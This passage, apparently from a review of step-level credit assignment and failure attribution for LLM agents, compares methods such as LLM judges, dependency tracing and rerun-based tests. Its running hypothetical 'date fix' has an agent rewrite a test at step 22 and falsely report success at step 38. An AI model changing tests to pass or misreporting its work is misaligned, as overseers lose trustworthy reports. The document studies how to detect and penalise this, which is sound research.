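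They also tested whether placement matters. An agent trained with reactions on the correct segments averaged 39.4% success across nine test domains, compared with 34.7% for one trained on the outcome reward alone. Moving every reaction by one segment eliminated this gain, lowering the average to 33.9%. Random reactions gave 32.7%.

Each of those figures comes from one training run, but the main comparison used three runs per method. In that comparison, correctly placed reactions raised the average from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Most of the gain came from telecommunications tasks, in which the user carries out the agent's instructions on a phone and reports what happened, so the reply describes the direct result of the preceding steps. In other tasks, the user may be unable to tell whether a tool call was correct.

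The users were again simulated, and the simulator supplied a private label with each message, such as "challenge" or "confirm", so the method didn't have to interpret the message text. Zhao, Wen and colleagues describe the link between a reaction and the preceding segment as an assumption, and don't claim that the segment always caused the reaction. The date fix has only one segment, so all 40 steps would get the same −1, and the critique was supposed to improve on such uniform credit.

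### Matching messages against a list

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use a cruder version of the rule that needs no judge. They train agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and compare each message from the simulation with two lists of phrases. "Nothing happens" scores −1, messages that begin "You open" or "You pick up" score +1, and messages that match neither list score 0. A second score penalizes a run of recent steps with only negative messages, and gives a smaller penalty to a run with no positive ones.

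The two scores become a weight that multiplies the step's share of the final reward:

$$w_t = \text{clip}(1 + \lambda(\alpha\, c_t^{\text{message}} + \beta\, c_t^{\text{history}}),\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max})$$

Here α and β set the strength of the two scores, λ sets the strength of the whole adjustment, and "clip" keeps the weight within fixed limits. With λ = 0.4, α = 1.5 and a history score of zero, a positive message raises the weight to 1.6 and a negative one lowers it to 0.4. Because the weight multiplies the reward, useful and useless steps both still get zero in a failed episode with no intermediate rewards. The method therefore mostly redistributes credit within successful episodes.

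The full method scored 95.3% on ALFWorld with a small model, compared with 92.0% without any reweighting. Removing only the message score gave 91.4%, and removing only the history score gave 91.0%. Using either score alone was therefore no better than not reweighting, so the evidence favours only using both together.

A phrase list suits ALFWorld because the environment has a small set of stock replies. It would have trouble with shell output, because many commands print nothing when they succeed and a successful search for the word "error" prints that word. It would have even more trouble with a critique, where "nothing wrong with the parser" is praise.

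### Comments attached to a step

A person can make clear which step their feedback is about by commenting on that step directly. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators who work alongside a graphical-interface agent as it runs. They accept one of the agent's suggested steps or replace it with a better thought and action, so each correction is tied to the right step. The agent then continues from there.

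Live comments lack hindsight, though. An annotator who had not read the configuration file might let the guess at step 6 pass, since nothing looks wrong until the tests fail at step 31. Comments made afterwards avoid this problem, but the annotator must then reread the trajectory and decide which steps each comment applies to.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this kind of rereading. The tool divides a recorded episode into steps and shows the annotator questions such as "Was this step correct?" In the paper's example, a group of agents answers a trivia question correctly after eight wasted rounds of searching, and one agent reasons that a man is a software engineer, then confirms that he is an actor. Labeling each step separates these faults from the useful work.

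Cost is the main obstacle. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, covers 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps and calls labelling them by hand alone "prohibitively expensive". At 30 seconds per step, one pass would take about 525 hours. Zhu and colleagues report that their annotators needed less than five minutes to write one remark about a whole trajectory. At that rate, 1,794 trajectories would take at most 150 hours, assuming they took no longer to read. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) found that annotating whole trajectories cost 10 to 100 times less than annotating steps, but its annotators only recorded success or failure.

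Language models now do much of the initial labeling. In *Failure as a Process*, a model drafts the labels with supporting evidence, then two people review the complete trajectory and decide every label. In *Counsel* (2026), people similarly assess critiques that a judge wrote about single steps. Huang and colleagues' tool drafts labels for an episode in three to five seconds and costs a fraction of a cent per request. Two models agreed on 91% of the labels, but that test covered only 22 labels from six episodes, and two models can make the same mistake. Drafts also save less than these prices suggest if a person still has to read every step to check them.

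It is still unclear whether step comments train a better agent than a closing critique. Huang and colleagues did not train an agent on their labels. Liu and colleagues' robot experiments are encouraging, since success rose when users stopped the arm at the fault and supplied a correction, but the tasks were short and the user watched throughout. A direct test would have the same people write both kinds of feedback on the same long episodes, train one agent on each kind, and count the hours each took to write.

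## Placing a critique with a language model

Labelling steps by hand takes hours, and a timing rule can't divide one closing paragraph among 40 steps. A language model can read the paragraph together with the trajectory and assign different claims to different steps. Developers can set this up in several ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce.

In most tests of such judges, researchers give the judge the text of a failed trajectory, without a critique, and ask which step caused the failure. The same search procedures work with a critique, because a developer can add a claim such as "you changed the tests" to the judge's instructions. The scores are a less reliable guide to how well a judge places critiques, because the critic may have meant a step other than the one that caused the failure.

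In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a test collection that later papers often use. It contains 184 failed episodes from 127 systems, most of them teams of language-model agents that take turns. The agents had to answer questions by browsing the web or reading files. Three experts labelled one step in each episode as the decisive error. The 126 short logs, with 5 to 10 steps each, come from automatically assembled teams. The 58 long logs, with 5 to 130 steps each, come from a hand-built team called Magentic-One.

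Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures. The table gives the number of steps the judge has to read, counting a step each time it appears in the judge's input.

| Procedure | What the judge returns | Steps read, 40-step log | Steps read, 400-step log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | One step number and a reason | 40 | 400 |
| One step at a time | "Yes" or "no" for each step, until the first "yes" | Up to 820 | Up to 80,200 |
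| Halving | The half that more likely contains the error | 80 | About 800 |

At 5,000 tokens per step, roughly the rate in the SWE-bench figures given earlier, reading the 40-step log once takes 200,000 tokens. Halving takes 400,000, and going step by step takes up to 4.1 million. The measured token counts on the long Who&When logs are closer together, at 17,106, 34,659 and 87,720 per log respectively, partly because the step-by-step search stops as soon as the judge flags a step.

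### Reading the whole log at once

The judge receives the task and every step, and names the step where the mistake first occurred. In the date fix, a judge without the critique could justify naming step 6, where the agent guessed the time zone, or step 14, where it edited the parser. If the judge is also given the critique "you changed the tests", it should name step 22.

A judge that has the whole log can use hindsight, for example by assessing step 6 in light of a test failure at step 31. It can also recognize a pattern that no single step contains, such as five identical searches.

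With this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the exact step in the long logs about 4% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It came within five steps 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step search and 36% for halving. The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because two randomly chosen steps in a 29-step log lie within five of each other 34% of the time.

The same judge was better at naming the agent responsible, which it did correctly in 53.5% of cases across short and long logs. Zhang and colleagues therefore had it read the whole log to choose an agent, then searched only that agent's steps one by one. This raised exact matches on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 149,177 tokens per log. A critique can narrow the search with fewer tokens. For example, "Your summary made me think it was done" rules out every step except the agent's messages to the user.

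### Going step by step until the judge objects

In the second procedure, the judge reads the log up to the current step and answers whether that step contains an error that could hinder the work. If the answer is no, the judge moves to the next step, and the search ends at the first yes. The judge also has instructions to "avoid being overly critical".

In the date-fix example, the judge would probably pass steps 1 to 5. It might then flag step 6 because the agent assumed a time zone without reading the configuration. The search would then stop at a plausible cause before reaching the rewritten test or the false report. To place a whole critique, a developer would have to continue the search after each hit or repeat it for each claim with a narrower question, such as whether the current step alters a test.

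Because the judge stops at its first objection, a single false alarm keeps it from reaching later steps. If it wrongly objects to 5% of harmless steps, it reaches step 22 only 34% of the time (0.95^21 ≈ 0.34). Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it stops before step 22 about one time in five.

Like live annotators, the judge also lacks hindsight, so it may not flag the guess at step 6. Omissions are hard to place for a related reason. The agent had not read the configuration at step 1 either, so the judge has to decide at which step not having read it became a mistake.

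### Halving the log

The third procedure is a binary search. The judge decides whether the error is more likely in the first or second half of the log, and the search continues in that half. For the rewritten test, six correct answers would narrow the search for the date fix from steps 1–40 to 21–40, 21–30, 21–25, 21–23, 21–22 and finally 22.

After one wrong answer, the search continues in a part of the log that does not contain the step, and later answers can't correct the mistake. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

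A log isn't sorted the way a dictionary is, so one comparison can't reliably rule out half of it. The date fix has faults at steps 6 and 14 in its first half and at steps 22 and 38 in its second, so "which half contains the error?" has no clear answer. "Which half contains the rewritten test?" does have one, which suggests that halving may suit the claims in a critique better than an open search for a cause.

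Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* that the results of halving depend heavily on the logs. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, located the step 59.9% of the time in one collection of failures and 2.7% of the time in the short Who&When logs.

### What the three procedures scored

Zhang and colleagues ran each procedure with and without telling GPT-4o the correct answer to the question that the agents had failed to solve. These are the percentages of logs in which it named the exact step:

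| Logs | Random guess | Whole log | Step by step | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, answer withheld | 19.1 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Short, answer given | 19.1 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Long, answer withheld | 4.2 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Long, answer given | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The step-by-step column averages 14.2%, which is the paper's headline figure for its best method, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. On short logs with the answer withheld, all three procedures did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps.

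Providing the correct answer helped two of the procedures considerably on short logs. A critique may help in the same way, since it also contains information about what went wrong, often more specific than a correct answer. But providing the answer didn't consistently help on long logs, where help is most needed.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the procedures with three newer models on six sets of failed logs. The step-by-step search beat a single reading of the whole log in all 18 comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was small on Who&When (32.0% against 27.4% on short logs, and 19.0% against 18.4% on long ones) but large on AFTraj-2K (54.4% against 19.0%). The ranking does not hold for every model. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on short logs when it read the whole log at once (17.5%) than when it went step by step (10.6%).

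### Following dependencies back from the failure

An early mistake is often less noticeable than the trouble it causes. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe an episode in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then spends many steps trying to recover. A judge that looks for the worst step will tend to choose one of the failed recovery attempts, a problem they call "downstream contamination".

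Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to avoid it by tracing which steps relied on which. Their system first outlines how the work should have gone, using the task, the available tools and the wrong final result, but none of the steps in between. For the date fix, this outline might include reading the configuration before changing the parser. The outline comes first because a judge that starts with the log may adopt the agent's false assumption, since later steps often make sense given an earlier mistake.

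Next, the system divides the log into blocks, summarizes each at two levels of detail and marks the suspicious steps. In the date fix these might be steps 6, 14, 22, 31 and 38. A language model then labels how each suspicious step depends on each earlier one. Some plausible labels would be:

| Earlier step | Later step | Label | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: guess | 14: parser edit | Follow-up | The edit relied on the guess, so the blame moves back to step 6 |
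| 14: parser edit | 31: full test run | Follow-up | The tests ran on the edited parser, so the blame moves back again |
| 22: rewritten test | 31: full test run | No influence | The rewritten test did not produce this failure |
| 31: full test run | 38: report | Error shift | The agent saw a failure and reported success, which is a new fault |

Other labels mark steps that repeat earlier work, correct an earlier error or lead nowhere. The system keeps the three strongest candidates. For each, the judge considers whether the step introduced the error or inherited it, and whether correcting it would have produced the right result. It answers the second question by reasoning, without running the agent again. The judge picks the earliest candidate that passes both tests. It then compares that step with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, in case one of them is the right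 step instead.

If the configuration specified a different time zone, the search would probably select step 6. Steps 22 and 38 would fail the second test, because neither leaving the test unchanged nor writing an honest summary would have fixed the dates. Yet two of the critic's three sentences are about those steps. Dependency search therefore works well for a complaint like "the dates are an hour off" and poorly for one like "you changed the tests".

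The amount of work depends on how many steps look suspicious, because every pair of them needs a label. Five steps make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. Rafi and colleagues also warn that an error in one of the model's judgements can carry through to later stages, and that working in blocks can miss links between distant steps, such as the guess at step 6 and the failure at step 31.

Their best results on Who&When were 46.0% on short logs and 29.1% on long ones, each with a different model. An earlier method that also traces causes scored 37.3% and 10.3% with the same two models. In a version that used GPT-5.4-Mini, removing the dependency labels lowered the scores by 4.7 points on short logs and 3.4 on long ones (about two of the 58 long logs). Removing the layered summaries lowered them by 10.3 and 5.0 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from organizing the log well.

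Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues obtain the dependencies without asking a judge about each pair. They use a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text draws on earlier parts. Each step i first gets a score Sᵢ for how unusual the model's internal representation of it is. The method then adds a share of the scores of the later steps that drew on it:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\, S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

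The weight w is larger the more step t attends to step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 1, the failed test run at step 31 scores 0.9, and the guess at step 6 scores 0.5. If the steps that drew on the guess have a weighted average score of 0.7, and those that drew on the test run average 0.1, the totals are 1.2 for step 6 and 1.0 for step 31, so the blame moves from step 31 to step 6.

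With Qwen3.5-9B, this method found the labelled step in 47.6% of short logs and 34.5% of long ones. It does not learn from labelled steps directly, but the researchers used labels on a fifth of the logs to choose settings such as γ. It also has no obvious way to take a critique as input, because it scores steps from the model's internal signals without asking it a question.

### Stronger judges, and what small models leave unsaid

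Newer models find the labelled step far more often than GPT-4o did. In an October 2026 retest on Who&When, Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked several of them directly for that step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Judge | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
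| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The unrounded scores are multiples of 1.59 points on short logs and 3.57 points on long ones, which implies only about 63 short and 28 long test logs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 therefore differ by three correct answers on long logs, too few to rank them. Opus 5 got 10 of the 28 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 54%.

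Even so, the improvement over GPT-4o is large, and asking a strong model directly now works about as well on short logs as *FALAT*'s elaborate search did with weaker models. Long logs remain difficult. Opus 5 named the responsible agent in 82% of them but the exact step in only 36%.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail because they lack the relevant information or don't use it when answering. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. As each model read a log, they recorded the internal numbers it had computed by the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers, to tell labelled steps from the rest. In a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest sum.

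On short logs, the probes found the right step 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. The best of three ways of asking the same models found it 11% to 24% of the time. On long logs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time, and asking found it 4% to 18% of the time. The best large models still did better than the best probes, with 52% against 48% on short logs and 39% against 29% on long ones.

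Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the models know but "won't say" goes a little further than the evidence. The probes learned from labelled examples, which the prompts did not include, so the probes could have picked up the annotators' habits as well as the model's own assessment. The team also tested probes throughout each model without explaining how it chose which result to report. Choosing the result that scored best on the test logs would inflate the scores.

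A second experiment supports the conclusion more directly. The researchers identified the parts of each model that attended most to the faulty step, then fed the step those parts picked into the parts that write the answer. This raised accuracy on short logs to between 22% and 38%. The result suggests that a cheap local model might be better at locating the right step than its answers indicate. But a developer would need correctly labelled logs to train the probe, and a probe trained to find causes would not find the steps that a critic's remark about conduct refers to.

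### Logs with more than one fault

Each log in Who&When has one correct answer, but the critique of the date fix contains several complaints. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they could find in 148 logs, 841 in total. Some logs come from web research and others from bug fixes in SWE-bench. About 42% of the errors are wrongly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. Users complain about local faults like these, but they barely affect an outcome reward.

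A judge had to read the whole log and give the location and type of each error. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the research logs and 5% on the bug-fix logs. It scored 55% and 24% on location alone. Part of the difficulty was the length of the bug-fix logs, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Three of the eight models could not process them.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to assess each step separately, with a short prompt that can include neighbouring steps. Unlike the search in Who&When, the assessment continues after the first error. The judge doesn't reread the whole history for each step, so the amount of text it processes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the log. The method uses further prompts to find patterns across the episode, such as repeated tool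 calls.

With this method, 82% of the steps the system flagged on the research logs matched a human label, compared with 29% when the same model read whole logs. On the bug-fix logs, the figures were 86% and 7%. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Part of it may arise because the model reading whole logs recognized errors but gave the wrong identifiers for their steps. That would explain why it scored 7% on the bug-fix logs, where flags placed at random would have scored about 19%, the share of steps that people had labelled as faulty.

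These percentages measure precision, the share of flagged steps that are faulty. They don't measure recall, the share of faulty steps that the judge flags. If a log has ten faulty steps and the judge flags only the most obvious one, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

*Counsel* has the same limitation by design. Language models assessed each step of customer-service and data-analysis episodes and wrote a critique wherever they flagged an error. Professional data scientists then read the flagged steps and decided whether each critique was right, was in the right place but poorly reasoned, or should not have been there. They did not search the unflagged steps for errors because that would have taken much longer.

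The paper reports that people agreed with the strongest judge's locations about 88% of the time and with its reasoning about 65% of the time. Its published counts give slightly lower figures, 87% and 60% for Qwen3 and 84% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B was slightly less precise than Qwen3 but flagged 362 correct locations to Qwen3's 216. Precision alone can therefore mislead a developer who wants to catch every fault, for whom GPT-OSS-120B was the better judge.

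Extra reasoning reduced false alarms. People rejected 41% of the flags GPT-OSS-120B raised at low reasoning effort and 16% of those it raised at high effort. During training, a critique that points to the right step for the wrong reason will do little harm if it only lowers that step's score, but it could teach the wrong lesson if a system turns its text into a correction.

In *Counsel*, the model writes its own critique, so it can choose a fault it knows how to locate. A judge placing a person's critique must instead find whatever the person mentioned, including things the judge would have overlooked.

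### How far people agree on the faulty step

All of these scores treat human labels as correct, but people often struggle to identify the faulty step. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked 15% to 30% of their first labels as uncertain, and they still disagreed on some of the uncertain cases when they voted. They then discussed these cases until everyone agreed.

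The answers that the experts agreed on after discussion may not have been obvious. The guidelines asked them to choose the most serious mistake when several agents had made one, and to blame an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of a mistake can be subjective. A judge's choice of step may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the label.

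TRAIL's annotators seem to have agreed more, since reviewers changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of steps. But those reviewers, like *AutoLibra*'s, only checked existing labels. Madvil and colleagues found an episode where an agent made the same malformed tool call four times. The annotators twice assigned the error to the step where the model wrote the call, and twice to the tool's attempt to run it. The first choice is the useful one for training, because the model is updated only on text it wrote.

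Causing errors deliberately also gives reliable labels. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, uses injected errors, so its developers know where each one is. Jin and colleagues tested judges on 1,251 of its logs. GPT-5.6 Luna found the error 63.6% of the time when it checked the log step by step and 33.3% of the time when it was given the whole log. A scoring model that Jin and colleagues had trained on other logs from the same collection reached 91.4%.

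Their method scored only 33.3% on the long logs in Who&When, after training on a different set of failures. Who&When Pro is an easier test, since random guessing succeeds 26% of the time there and 6% of the time on the long logs. Training and test logs from the same collection also resemble each other. An injected error may also stand out from the surrounding text in ways that an agent's own mistake does not, and a trained model could learn to exploit that. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find the agent's guess at step 6, which looked like ordinary work at the time.

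### From the cause to the critic's meaning

If an annotator applied the Who&When rules to the date fix, they would probably label step 6 or step 14. A judge that answered "step 22" would score zero, even if its instructions had included the sentence "You changed the tests" and the critic meant step 22. Scores on these tests therefore don't show whether judges are good or bad at placing critiques.

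Some claims should be much easier to place than claims about bad results, which require the judge to find a cause. If a critique says the agent rewrote a test, the judge only has to recognize an edit to a test file, and a text search could find most of the candidate steps.

A judge that places critiques must also be able to name no step, for a remark about the result, or several steps, for a remark about repeated behaviour. The whole-log prompt in Who&When allows neither, because it requires the judge to name a single step and to blame an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. Given a mistaken or very general critique, a judge following this prompt would confidently assign it to the wrong step. The step-by-step search can at least reach the end of the log without finding a match.

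Critics are the best source of labels for this task. Immediately after writing a critique, they could mark the steps they had in mind, before seeing where a judge had put each claim. Researchers could do this for a sample of episodes and count the steps that the judge missed or wrongly added. The marks would show which steps the critic meant, but testing whether the critic was right about the cause would require an experiment.

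## Testing the blamed step by rerunning the episode

A developer can test a blamed step by changing it and seeing whether the episode ends differently. They restore the files, the conversation and everything else to their state just before the step, then let the agent continue from there. Each new run from a saved point is called a continuation.

### What makes an error decisive

Zhang and colleagues based their definition of a decisive error on the same idea. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a failed trajectory, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the resulting trajectory, then

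$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t(\tau) = 1\}$$

An error is decisive if Δ is 1. If several steps qualify, the earliest one, t*, gets the blame.

The annotators of Who&When applied this definition by reading, so they had to imagine how the rest of each episode would have gone. The definition is somewhat ambiguous about this, because it has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, correcting even a harmless slip at step 3 produces a success, and step 3 gets the blame. If the agent instead continues on its own, correcting step 6 may not be enough, because the agent could still get the parser edit at step 14 wrong. Reruns test this second reading, which is more useful for training because it concerns what this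 particular agent would do.

Some failures may have no turning point. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 596 failed episodes from airline and retail tasks. At each point in an episode, a program checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce the right final records. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 episodes (36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the retail ones). In many of the others, the agent may have left out something it could have done at any time.

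### Lucky recoveries

A language model samples its actions, so two continuations from the same point can end differently, and a single success after changing step 6 could be luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents succeed without any change. They collected 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, from agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. They kept only failures that the agents usually repeated when restarted from an early point. Yet when they restored an episode at a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let it continue, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

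*CausalFlow* (2026) marks a step as responsible if at least one of several replacement actions leads to success. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering anyway, at least one of five useless replacements will be followed by success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). *VERSE* (2026), which reruns coding tasks, counts a repair only if a second rerun also succeeds. With the same 20% chance, a useless repair would pass 4% of the time, but a repair that works half the time would pass only 25%.

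Canale and Soulis instead control for luck by running five continuations with the replacement action and five with the original, then scoring the difference in success rates. In one episode, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Most of the 13 models tested replaced that email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Two models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and successes rose from none to three. Another changed a refund at step 42, and successes fell from three to none.

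Both step 34 and step 43 look decisive here. The rule of taking the earliest decisive step would select step 34, although correcting step 43 worked more often. The test also depends on the replacement action, so a model can choose the right step and still score badly by proposing a poor replacement.

Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that early steps also tend to seem responsible for a failure because rerunning from an early step gives the agent a second chance at every later decision. The agent in the date fix succeeds in three of eight attempts, so rerunning it from step 1 would rescue the episode about three times in eight, even if all it did at step 1 was list some files. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a rerun still makes a detectable difference. If the agent could still have saved the date fix by investigating the failed tests at step 32, this rule would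 select step 32, while Zhang and colleagues' rule would select step 6.

### Two errors at once

Suppose the agent guessed the wrong time zone at step 6 and also swapped the day and month at step 14, and either mistake alone would make the tests fail. If we correct only one, the other will still make them fail. Changing one step at a time will therefore identify neither step as a cause of the failure, unless the agent happens to avoid the second mistake on the rerun.

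Other mistakes cause a failure only when they occur together. Correcting either one then makes the episode succeed, so each looks fully responsible, and the earliest-step rule assigns the blame to the earlier one.

Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The method adds the errors to an otherwise good episode in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes to the failure. With two errors, the first one added gets all the blame if either is enough to cause the failure, and the second gets it if the failure needs both. Averaging over the two orders gives each error half the blame in both cases. In a synthetic test with two jointly necessary errors, Shah's program estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples, and the number of combinations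 grows very quickly with the number of steps.

### PROVER: let a judge choose what to test

Monte Carlo estimation averages the results of many continuations from some point to estimate an agent's chance of success from there. Doing this at every step takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each step of a 40-step episode would take about 6,560 further steps if each ended at the same step as the original, and a 400-step episode would need about 641,600.

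PROVER, which Jung and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses a judge to decide where to use the reruns. Training starts with a normal GRPO group of eight attempts. If one, two or three of them succeed, PROVER gives the judge the full shortest successful attempt and short previews of the failed ones. The judge can also search the failed attempts and read parts of them. It looks for a problem that several failures share, then picks the shortest segment of the successful attempt that solves or avoids that problem. A segment can be at most four steps long and can't include the last step.

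PROVER then restores the episode just before and just after the segment and runs eight continuations from each point with the current policy. The segment's estimated advantage is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \hat{V}_{\text{after}} - \hat{V}_{\text{before}}$$

If the difference is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise it leaves the advantages unchanged. PROVER uses the continuations only for measurement and does not train the policy on them.

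The date bug qualifies because three of its eight attempts succeeded. Suppose the agent read the configuration file at step 5 of the shortest successful attempt, and the judge selects that step. Three of eight continuations succeed when started just before step 5, and six of eight succeed when started just after it. The difference in success rate is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. Every token in this attempt already had an advantage of 0.625, so adding the difference to the tokens at step 5 raises theirs to 1.0, while the rest stay at 0.625.

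### How much eight continuations can show

Sixteen continuations are a small sample. The standard error of the difference, a measure of its typical random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{8}} \approx 0.23$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, so reading the file might have made no difference. Halving the error would take 32 continuations on each side.

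Keeping only positive estimates lets some of this noise into training, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the agent succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment. With eight continuations from each point, the estimated difference will be positive about 40% of the time, negative 40% and exactly zero 20%. PROVER discards the negative estimates and keeps the positive ones, so the useless segment receives a bonus averaging 0.24 whenever its estimate is positive.

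Noise can't explain all the bonuses, though. Starting a rerun before or after a useless segment makes no difference to its chance of success, so noise alone would give the segment a positive estimate at most half the time. On SearchQA, where agents answer questions by searching a text collection, segments chosen by four different judges got positive estimates 58.5% to 72.4% of the time, so some of them must have helped. Jung and colleagues also tested segments chosen at random from the same kind of successful attempts. Only 19.5% of these got a positive estimate, even though they were longer on average (2.4 steps, compared with 1.0 to 1.5).

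### Whether the tested credit trains better agents

Jung and colleagues trained two small models on SearchQA, household tasks in ALFWorld, and shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the average score across the three, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with an equal number of extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
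| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Giving GRPO the extra attempts didn't help, so the gain came from how PROVER used its continuations. The judge's choice of segments also mattered. With randomly chosen segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. A stronger judge was not necessarily better, since the average was 62.4% with GPT-5.4 and 64.4% with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Each score in the table comes from three evaluation runs, which don't show how much a second training run would change it.

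*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit directly from a judge's labels, without rerunning the episode. The judge sees the whole attempt and the correct answer, then labels each search good or bad. Good searches share a fixed amount of credit, bad ones get none, and training combines this credit with the GRPO advantage. In the paper's own experiments, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 35.3% to 38.4%.

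PROVER beat CriticSearch in five of six comparisons with the same model as judge. But PROVER's judge also compares several attempts and credits only one segment, so reruns may not account for the whole difference. A cleaner test would give the judge's chosen segments a fixed bonus without running any continuations.

PROVER increased the number of tokens the larger model generated by only 2.4% to 16.8%, depending on the task. It tests one segment per eligible group, and the episodes last at most 50 steps. Testing step 6 of the date fix would take up to 552 steps, compared with 320 for the original eight attempts.

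### Testing blame instead of praise

PROVER only adds credit to parts of successful attempts, but its comparison of success rates before and after a step could be extended to check a complaint about a failed attempt. If three of eight continuations succeed from just before the time zone guess and one of eight succeeds from just after, the estimated advantage is −0.25. Keeping only negative estimates would penalize some harmless steps by chance, just as PROVER rewards some useless ones. Keeping both positive and negative estimates avoids that bias, although each estimate is still noisy.

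This comparison measures a step against what the agent usually does at that point. If the agent nearly always guesses the time zone, its success rate will be about the same before and after the guess, however harmful guessing is. A critique is most useful for this kind of habit.

The critique "You should have read the config first" avoids the problem because it supplies a replacement action. A developer can have the agent read the file at step 6, run several continuations, and compare them with continuations in which it repeats its guess, as Canale and Soulis do. This works even when all eight original attempts failed, a case that PROVER skips. But a difference near zero after eight continuations is weak evidence against the critic, since a real effect of 0.2 would be smaller than the standard error in the worked example.

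### Substitutes that need no reruns

Some methods try to estimate a step's contribution from attempts that already exist. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce HCAPO, which shows the model the successful outcome and measures how probable it now finds each action it took. Dividing by the average over the episode's T steps gives

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

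HCAPO keeps ρ within fixed limits and multiplies the episode's reward by ρ. If three actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their multipliers are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The model only has to score text it has already written, and this scoring takes about 8.3% of the training time.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from an earlier paper. That paper's own method, which compares attempts that reach the same situation, scored nearly as well, at 90.8% and 72.8%.

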